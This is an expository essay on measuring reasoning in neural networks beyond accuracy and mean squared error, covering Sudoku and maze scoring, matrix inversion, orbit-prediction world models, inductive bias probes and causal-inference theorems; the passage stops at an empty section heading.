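# Measuring reasoning in neural networks beyond accuracy and mean squared error

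## What accuracy and mean squared error measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training tunes the parameters on example problems until the outputs come close to the desired answers. Evaluation then tests the network on problems that were not used in training. Researchers have built networks that fill in Sudoku grids, find routes through mazes and invert matrices. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it answers questions by producing one piece at a time. It often writes out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the answer.

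Most evaluations of reasoning in neural networks report either accuracy or mean squared error (MSE). Accuracy is the share of test problems that the network gets right. MSE is the average squared difference between the numbers it predicts and the true ones. Both scores compare final answers with reference answers, regardless of how the network reached them. That is often enough when someone only needs the answer, such as a finished Sudoku. But people also take a high score as a sign that the network reasons well, and that conclusion needs more evidence.

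### The formulas

Suppose a test has N problems, with reference answers yᵢ and network answers ŷᵢ. Then

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. For an answer with many parts, such as a grid of 81 digits, the evaluator has to decide what agreement means. The strictest choice is exact match: every part must agree, or the whole answer scores 0.

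For n predicted numbers,

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)²

Because of the square, one error of 10 weighs as much as a hundred errors of 1. MSE also has no fixed scale. A value of 0.25 is tiny if the true numbers run into the hundreds and hopeless if they are all below 0.1. The coefficient of determination, R², gets round this by comparing the network with a lazy predictor that always answers with the mean of the true values, ȳ:

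R² = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²

A perfect network has an R² of 1, and one no better than the lazy predictor has 0. Negative values are possible too.

Puzzles, quiz questions and school maths problems have answers that are right or wrong, so evaluators use accuracy. A matrix inverse or the predicted orbit of a planet can be nearly right, so evaluators usually use mean squared error or R². The choice is partly a matter of taste. In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) on numerical matrix problems and still reported accuracy, counting an output as correct if it fell within a tolerance such as 5%.

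### Energy-based solvers, 2022 to 2026

One family of solvers shows both scores in use. It begins with IREM, which Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, built around a learned function E(x, y). The function takes a problem x and a candidate answer y and returns one number, the energy, which should be lowest for the right answer. To solve a problem, IREM starts from a random candidate and moves it downhill again and again:

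yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − λ∇E(x, yₜ₋₁)

Here ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest and λ is the step size. The model can take more steps on harder problems. Training takes a few of these steps, then adjusts E to reduce the squared distance between the final candidate and the true answer, so squared error is both the training target and the test score.

IREM reached an MSE of 0.0108 when inverting 20 × 20 matrices, and 0.2083 on worse-conditioned ones, which are closer to having no inverse. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduced IREM's successor, IRED, which descends through a series of energy landscapes, from smooth to sharper, and reached 0.0095 and 0.2063. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.1 and 0.45 per entry. An ordinary feedforward network scored 0.2150 on the harder matrices. IRED's squared error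 there is only 4% lower, which is weak evidence that one network reasons about matrices and the other does not.

Du and colleagues scored Sudoku by accuracy instead. IRED got 99.4% on a standard test set, where puzzles start with 31 to 42 digits filled in, and 62.1% on a harder set with 17 to 34. RRN, an older network, got 99.8% on the standard set but 28.6% on the harder one, so the standard results alone would favor the network that does far worse on puzzles with fewer starting digits.

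The current state of the art, which is higher again, comes from *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). Its model still searches downhill in energy, but the search improves an internal state of the network, and a final step reads the answer off that state. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of 422,786 difficult puzzles in which all 81 cells must be right, the model solved 99.4% with a single attempt and 99.9% when it made five attempts and kept the one with the lowest energy. IRED also scored 99.4%, but on a different and easier set of puzzles, so the matching figures don't show equal performance.

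### The scoring rule already decides what counts as success

A Sudoku grid with 80 of its 81 cells right scores 98.8% if the evaluator counts correct cells and 0% if the evaluator counts correct grids. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) examined the failures of a small recurrent solver with a grid accuracy of about 86% and found that a failed grid typically had only one to three wrong cells, all in the same row or box. The same solver would score above 99% if the evaluator counted cells.

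The gap between cells right and puzzles solved is wider for weaker networks. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a plain Transformer, which makes one pass over the puzzle, on Sudoku-Extreme. It got about 61% of cells right and solved between 0 and 0.4% of 500 test puzzles. The 61% overstates its ability because it includes the digits printed in the puzzle. One puzzle in the paper has 23 printed digits, so a program that copied them and got every other cell wrong would score 28%.

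Accuracy can also mislead on mazes. The Maze-Hard benchmark asks for the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze and stores one correct path per maze, although many mazes have several equally short ones. Chen and colleagues reproduced the stored paths exactly with a standard search that breaks ties in a fixed order of directions. Their model scored 87.4% under exact match, but the same outputs scored 94.1% when any shortest path was accepted, so about half of the apparent failures were other shortest paths. Measuring the share of correct cells can instead hide failures, because most of a maze is walls and open floor that the network only has to copy. Rodrigues and Kang studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that refines two internal states over repeated passes. Blanking one of those states throughout a run changed the share of correct cells by less than one percentage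 point, while the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 points.

Numerical scores are open to the same trouble, and a small matrix makes it visible. The inverse of a matrix A is the matrix that gives the identity (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) when multiplied by A. Writing matrices row by row, take

A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]], with inverse [[101, −100], [−100, 100]].

Suppose a network outputs 102 in place of 101 and gets the other three entries exactly right. The total squared error is 1, so the MSE is 0.25. R² is still about 0.99998 because the true entries vary so much around their mean. Yet A times the network's answer is [[2, 0], [1, 1]], which is far from the identity. Using the network's answer as the inverse to solve a system of equations could give a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

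Charton's best model for inverting 5 × 5 matrices scored 98.2% when he compared its output with the true inverse at 5% tolerance, and 89.6% when he multiplied the output by the input and compared the product with the identity. At 0.5% tolerance, the scores were 84.5% and 23.7%. Nearly all the failures under the second rule were on badly conditioned matrices, and Charton attributed them to a mathematical limit that affects every numerical algorithm, not to how the network works. That explanation seems fair, but in those cases the user still gets a matrix that doesn't work as an inverse.

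An MSE also depends on which matrices are in the test set. *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion* (Ji, Wu and Xi, 2025) proved a strong form of this for a broad class of modern networks. As a matrix approaches one that has no inverse, the entries of its true inverse grow without limit, but the network's output over any small region stays bounded. For any chosen bound, the error therefore exceeds it near such a point, and the average error exceeds it over some region of matrices. A test set that leaves out this region can produce a small MSE for a network that fails badly inside it.

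### Twelve pencils and four claims

Even when it is clear how to compare answers, accuracy can give credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Suppose pencils cost £2 for 3, and someone asks a language model for the price of 12. The correct price is £8, since 12 pencils make four groups of three. If the model writes "12 − 6 + 2 = 8", its answer counts as correct. But its written steps amount to subtracting 4 from the number of pencils, which gives the correct price only for 12. For 15 pencils, the same rule gives £11 instead of £10.

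An evaluator looking at that £8 may want to make any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **The answer is right.** A reference answer settles this, and here the claim is true.
- **The answer survives change.** The evaluator has to alter the problem in ways that should not defeat a sound method, by asking about 15 pencils, say, or has to run the same question several times. The faulty rule fails at once.
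- **The steps are valid.** Each step must be true and must follow from what came before. The arithmetic in "12 − 6 + 2 = 8" is true, but nothing in the price of the pencils licenses taking away 6.
- **The reasons produce the answer.** The answer must depend on the reasons that justify it. A model might write "12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8", every step valid, after recalling the 8 from a similar exercise in its training data. The working would then be decoration.

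A model's accuracy on hard puzzles is poor evidence that it can solve easy ones. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested HRM, which solves 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, on grids with only one row or even one cell left blank. HRM reached and kept the right answer on only about 75% of these puzzles, and sometimes failed with a single cell to fill. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this problem but raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem or its repair.

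The pencil example also shows that an explanation can be faithful without being valid. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the output, so if the model really does compute 12 − 6 + 2, its trace is faithful even though the method is bad. The last claim on the list is stronger because it also requires the reasons to be good.

### Three senses of causal validity

Evaluators call this last property causal validity. They test for it with interventions, in which they set one quantity, leave the rest of the system alone, and record what changes. The term "causal validity" covers at least three questions, depending on where the evaluator intervenes.

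An evaluator can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the trace, for instance changing "12 ÷ 3 = 4" to "12 ÷ 3 = 5", and letting the model finish. If the answer changes from £8 to £10, the model was using that line. If it stays at £8, the model probably either reached the answer another way or corrected the error, and a careful test has to distinguish between the two.

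An evaluator can also test whether the computation inside the network follows the right procedure. Of the two tests, only this one applies to HRM and the energy-based solvers, which write no trace. The evaluator has to change internal states rather than just read them, because a network can hold information it doesn't use. Rodrigues and Kang could read facts about a Sudoku, such as whether a row broke the rules, from HRM's internal state with about 90% accuracy. But erasing the directions that carried this information hurt performance no more than erasing random directions, so they found no sign that HRM relied on it in that form.

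A network can have a low MSE without having learned cause and effect. Suppose a network predicts pencil sales from price, using the records of a shop that discounts pencils every September. Its MSE could be very low, because low prices and high sales occur together in the records. But much of the September rush comes from the start of the school year, so if the manager cut the price in March, the network would predict a rush that would not happen. Testing the network on more of the shop's past records would not reveal this mistake as long as every discount in them falls in September.

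A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might divide and multiply correctly in its internal computation while having learned nothing about what drives pencil sales. Or it might correctly forecast the effect of a price cut, then give an explanation that doesn't match how it computed the forecast.

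## Why equal error does not mean equal reasoning

The network that forecast pencil sales matched the shop's records because, in those records, price cuts always coincided with the start of the school year. A network that had separated the two influences could match the records just as well. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so we cannot tell from the evidence which one is right. Error scores have the same weakness because they depend only on a network's answers.

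### Two formulas with zero error

Suppose a quantity y always equals 2·x₁, and a second variable, x₂, happens to equal x₁ in every recorded case. One model computes 2·x₁ and another computes 2·x₂. Both have an MSE of 0, and collecting more records of the same kind will not separate them. In fact every formula of the form

ŷ = a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂

fits perfectly, whatever the value of a. Which one comes out of training depends on details that have nothing to do with the truth. Gradient descent, the standard training method, would settle on x₁ + x₂ if both weights started at zero, because the two variables are identical in the data and so their weights receive identical updates.

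Now intervene. Set x₂ at random, independently of x₁, and leave the rule for y alone. Let both variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The first model still makes no errors. For the second,

MSE = E[(2x₂ − 2x₁)²] = 4(E[x₂²] − 2E[x₁x₂] + E[x₁²]) = 4(1 − 0 + 1) = 8

where E stands for the average. Always answering 0, the mean of y, would give an MSE of only 4, so the second model now has an R² of −1. The compromise x₁ + x₂ has an MSE of 2.

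The intervention exposes the difference because it breaks the link between x₁ and x₂. Doubling both variables would also give the models unfamiliar inputs, but every formula in the family would still have zero error.

### Same test score, different behavior

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell different stories about it. A researcher who wants to predict something from five of 30 available variables can choose the five in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the lowest error but imply that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Statisticians who want to know how their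 data arose therefore cannot tell which of the equally good models generated the data, as Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, extended this point to modern networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first case counts determine only that difference. For illustration, suppose one model has β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another has β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early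 counts equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first model and under 5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example is a real case much like x₁ and x₂. Many gene variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so a model can use any variant in a cluster to predict a trait. They built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that used different variants from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British patients, but their errors on non-British patients varied far more, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (correlation 0.135).

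Even the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can affect what a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the training data had forced one shortcut on the network, all 50 copies should have lost about the same amount of accuracy. The spread suggests that the data allowed more than one shortcut and that the seed determined which one each copy learned.

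### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Planetary motion offers a cleaner test because the true rule is known. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between bodies,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses.

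In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On unseen solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its MSE one step ahead was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for repeating the last position, and 100 steps ahead its MSE was still about a thousand times lower than that baseline's.

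Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small new task, to predict the force on a planet. In one experiment they gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In another they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions. The search produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. Two of these were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

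For comparison, the researchers built a simple predictor, which they call an oracle. It receives the true masses, relative positions and velocities and copies the forces from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so neither the search program nor the number of examples can explain the network's failure.

But the oracle had a large advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path, so the recorded positions contain very little information about it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this advantage by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

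The five formulas do not necessarily represent five laws inside the network. They all describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search that fits short formulas to poor predictions may well return a different formula each time. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that near-perfect orbit prediction did not give the network a usable version of Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, giving them ten force values per solar system without saying what the numbers represented. Most predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since surpassed those three.

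### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the examples allow many. If a network has learned that its sequences track some underlying state, it should need only a few labels that depend on the state to give the same label to other sequences in the same state.

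The simplest test case for the inductive bias probe is a lattice, a walk along a line of five positions. Each walk starts at position 1, and each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they share a state.

1. Choose the world model to test, in the form of a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to each sequence x.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 sequences with the labels of their states.
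3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on those 100 examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences, and count how often they agree.

Write m_D(x) for the prediction on sequence x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

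D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

with the probabilities taken over pairs of sequences and over datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, giving the same prediction to sequences that share one. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. Two different states receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of only 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

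Neither R-IB nor D-IB means much alone. A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, while one that answers by coin toss gets an R-IB of 0 and a perfect D-IB. An untrained network came close to the coin-toss result on the board game Othello, with an R-IB of 0.23 and a D-IB of 0.99.

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's discs. The networks saw only lists of moves, and the state to recover was the board. The table shows results for five kinds of network trained to predict the next move, with an untrained transformer for comparison. Unlike a transformer, the other four kinds read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it.

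| Network | Legal top predictions, Othello | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, untrained | – | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

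All five trained networks chose legal moves 100% of the time on the lattice, yet their R-IB ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. On Othello, three networks that each chose legal moves 99.9% of the time also differed on the probe, though by less.

A network can predict legal moves well without keeping track of the board partly because many different boards allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer's D-IB on Othello was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The network tended to treat boards as the same when their differences did not matter for its training task.

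In a version of the probe for the orbit network, the labels were numbers calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities, and the comparison used squared distances between predictions instead of agreement. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

Training the transformer on 20 million Othello games did not improve its scores on the probe; R-IB stayed the same and D-IB fell. But the same training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge which player had more discs on the board. The network must have learned something useful about the board that the probe missed.

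Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores do better on such new tasks, citing correlations of up to 0.97 without their signs. One of these, 0.96, is for accuracy at judging whether black has more discs along the edge of the board. Recalculating it from their published scores gives −0.96, so networks with a higher combined probe score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), did worse. The correlation weakens to about −0.4 without a single outlier, the untrained RNN. Either way, the published numbers do not support the claim that a high probe score predicts better performance on new tasks.

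### Forces or ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit network's failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the network learn a separate internal code for every bin, so neighboring positions started out with unrelated codes. After training, the best linear readout of true position from these codes had an R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

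Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain numerical coordinates and trained them on squared error. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors in their own predictions. Their data were simpler too, with one planet orbiting a fixed star of constant mass.

They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. Over a short time step Δt,

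r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the current motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the star.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to see what each network had computed. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to match some quantity. In the network given two past positions, probes matched the force with an R² of about 0.999, but they matched the parameters of the ellipse (its two axes, and a vector for its direction and elongation) with an R² of only about 0.9. In the network given 100 past positions, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

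The Keplerian network made the better predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by forecast error would pick the one that, on this evidence, fits curves instead of calculating forces. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage to resistance to noise, and the equation above shows why. If each recorded position has an independent error of typical size σ, the straight-line part alone, 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt), has a typical error of √5·σ, or about 2.2σ. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages much of the error away.

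### Is the ellipse a mistake?

Newton's law implies that a single planet around a fixed star moves in an exact ellipse, so the long-context network has not learned anything false. In a February 2026 blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu defends the network as a valid world model. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several models can work equally well when there is only one task. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse would fail.

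This seems right, and it fits the example of x₁ and x₂. The force and the ellipse give the same predictions until something breaks the link between them. An evaluator could break it by giving the planet a sudden push. A network that calculates forces should recover once it has two positions from after the push, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new for some time. Doubling the star's mass would be a less useful test of these two networks because every training orbit had the same star. Force therefore depended on position alone, and training gave neither network information about the effect of mass. For the same reason, reading force at 0.999 is weaker evidence of Newton's law than it sounds.

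As with HRM, a network may not use the information a probe can read from it. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, could read the state of a simulated world from every network they tested, but changing the internal values along the probes' directions often did not change the predictions to match. The names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" are based on this kind of probe reading.

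A later study suggests that the link between forecasting orbits and representing force is even weaker. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size as Vafa's on two-body systems. Adding a component that handles the bodies' relative positions and motions cut the forecast MSE from 0.203 to 0.063 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from Earth to the sun). Yet a linear probe for acceleration had a normalized error of 0.99 both with and without the component, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

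Christou and colleagues did not get better forecasts either when they trained networks to output the force as well. The average MSE was 4.9 with that extra training and 1.1 without it, but the three runs of each varied so much that this is weak evidence that the extra training made forecasts worse. They also fine-tuned nine kinds of network on 25 known forces per orbit. The kind that learned the direction of the force best did not forecast best, though that comparison used only one pretrained network of each kind.

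Evaluators can sometimes find flaws that a low mean squared error (MSE) hides by checking predictions against a physical law. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to simulate a frictionless pendulum, whose energy should stay constant. Its MSE was only 0.00034, but the energy varied 36,000 times as much as in the reference simulation. That ratio exaggerates the failure, because the reference energy varied only through tiny numerical errors. The predicted energy varied by about 0.02 units, while energies could differ by about 14 units between pendulums. The predictions violate conservation of energy, but whether that matters depends on how long the simulation has to run and what it is used for.

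Error scores are more informative about a model's reasoning when the test breaks more of the correlations in the training data. One theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does well across a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

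## When accuracy under interventions is enough

A reductionist could accept all of this and still hold that good reasoning is just accuracy. On this view, the pencil forecaster and the orbit network looked good only because their tests were too narrow. Wider tests would fix this, and if a network kept giving right answers under enough interventions, there would be no further questions about its reasoning. The theorem about agents and interventions is the best argument for this view. But the theorem depends on interventions, and a medical example shows why more data collected without them would not be enough.

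### A drug that seems to work

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented disease as an example. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors usually give patients with high blood pressure a drug for the disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. For 10,000 patients, these probabilities give the following numbers of survivors.

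| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 of 2,150 | 245 of 350 |
| Not resistant | 0 of 750 | 2,025 of 6,750 |
| All | 2,150 of 2,900 (74%) | 2,270 of 7,100 (32%) |

If doctors gave the drug to everyone, only the 2,500 resistant patients would survive (25%), whereas 4,000 would survive (40%) if they gave it to nobody. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points. But a network whose only input is whether a patient took the drug minimizes MSE by predicting a 74% chance of survival for patients who took it and 32% for those who didn't. Anyone who reads the difference as the drug's effect will conclude that it raises survival by 42 points.

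This is confounding, because resistance influences both who takes the drug and who survives. A trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug is an intervention that exposes the confounding. In the trial, the network's MSE rises from 0.21 to 0.34, which is worse than the 0.22 from always predicting the trial's overall survival rate.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which researchers call the causal hierarchy.

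- **Seeing.** How many of the people who took the drug survived? In symbols, this is P(Y | X).
- **Doing.** How many would survive if doctors gave it to everyone? This is P(Y | do(X)), where "do" marks an intervention.
- **Imagining otherwise.** Would the patients who died untreated have lived if they had taken it? In the example there are 4,830 of them, and the drug would have saved 105.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the facts at one level almost never determine the answers to all the questions at the next. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the levels of seeing and doing. For instance, the drug records would look the same in a world where the drug does nothing and background factors determine both who takes it and who survives. In that world, 44% of patients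 survive whatever the doctors do.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers get past this barrier by ruling out some causal systems in advance, often using expert knowledge. For example, someone who knows that blood pressure is the only patient characteristic doctors consider when choosing whom to treat can compare treated and untreated patients at each blood pressure level, then weight the levels by their number of patients. This gives the correct 25% and 40%, but the records alone could not have justified the comparison.

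### What success under every shift implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it does well however the environment changes. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which a utility function then scores. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is the predicted number and the utility is minus the squared error. The environment is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has fixed probabilities given its direct causes. The agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

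δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the data. Richens and Everitt consider interventions that change a variable regardless of the other variables' values, for example by fixing it or adding a constant to it. They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. The agent receives a description of the shift but is not retrained.

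The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score. This is true of most forecasts but not of a thermostat.
- No single policy is best in every environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the shifts.
- The variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
- Whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the utility function.

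The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent has to predict whether a patient will live or die, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A perfect agent predicts death if everyone gets the drug, because 25% survive, and also if nobody does, because 40% survive. These two predictions reveal nothing about the drug's effect. So the tester mixes in another intervention, which guarantees survival. With probability q the patient faces the ordinary disease, with survival rate s, and with probability 1 − q the patient is certain to live. The overall chance of survival is qs + (1 − q), and the agent should switch its prediction when this equals one half:

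q* = 1 / (2(1 − s)), and therefore s = 1 − 1 / (2q*)

If the agent switches at q = 2/3 when everyone gets the drug and at q = 5/6 when nobody does, the tester can calculate both survival rates and therefore how much harm the drug does. The full proof repeats this kind of step, working back from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes. This recovers the whole causal graph upstream of the score, and its probabilities, in all but a negligible set of finely tuned environments.

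An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret never exceeds 0.05, the tester would estimate survival at 21–29% with the drug and 37–43% without it, which is enough to see the harm. With regret of up to 0.2, the ranges widen to 6–38% and 25–50%. These overlap, so the drug might appear to make no difference. Richens and Everitt proved that when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and that weak causal links may go undetected. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

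This is a strong result for the reductionist, because it rules out any shortcut that ignores causes and still works under every shift. But the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from its decisions. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would also qualify. The reductionist can reply that no real network could store such a table for a large environment. That seems right, but the reply is weaker when the environment has only a few variables.

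The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine which variable causes which, no training method can guarantee low regret under every shift without further assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

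### Many tasks in one environment

Evaluators often vary the task but keep the environment fixed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what success at many tasks implies. Their agent moves between a finite number of fully observable states and receives multi-step goals, such as reaching a door and then pressing a switch. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to that depth.

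From such an agent's choices, a tester can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. The method offers the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to bet either that a door will open on at most 30 of its next 100 pushes or that it will open on more than 30. A competent robot's choice shows roughly whether the probability that a push opens the door is above or below 30%.

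Richens and colleagues proved that the theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent's choices can be optimal without containing any usable information about these probabilities. They also tried their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, about as fast as the formula predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents than the original proof required.

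A model that predicts what follows each action contains less information than a causal model. If two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually don't show which of them affects the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing this, but needs to know it to adapt to interventions on the variables. Testing a system on many tasks therefore doesn't show whether it can adapt when its environment is changed.

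### Turning the theorem into a test

No evaluator can try every intervention. A practical test starts with a list of those that matter where the network will be used. For the drug network, the list might include giving the drug to everyone, giving it to nobody, and giving it only to patients with normal blood pressure. The evaluator then samples cases under each intervention σ, from experiments or a simulator, and computes the accuracy A(σ). The results need two summary numbers:

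mean = Σ w(σ)·A(σ)

worst case = min A(σ)

The weights w(σ) reflect how likely each intervention is, and add up to 1. If ten interventions are equally likely, and a network scores 98% under nine of them and 40% under the other, its mean accuracy is 92.2%, which would make it look safe if reported without the worst case of 40%.

The worst-case score is also noisy. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 90% under each of 20 interventions, and the evaluator tests 50 cases of each. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 81% on average, by chance alone. Retesting the lowest-scoring intervention on new cases removes this bias.

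Accuracy can also be too coarse. A network that always predicts death, regardless of the drug, is 75% accurate when everyone takes the drug and 60% accurate when nobody does. A network that encodes both survival rates, but nothing else about the patient, makes the same predictions, so it gets the same scores. The evaluator can tell them apart by having the networks output probabilities and scoring those by MSE, or by using mixtures as in the proof.

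### Questions about what would have happened

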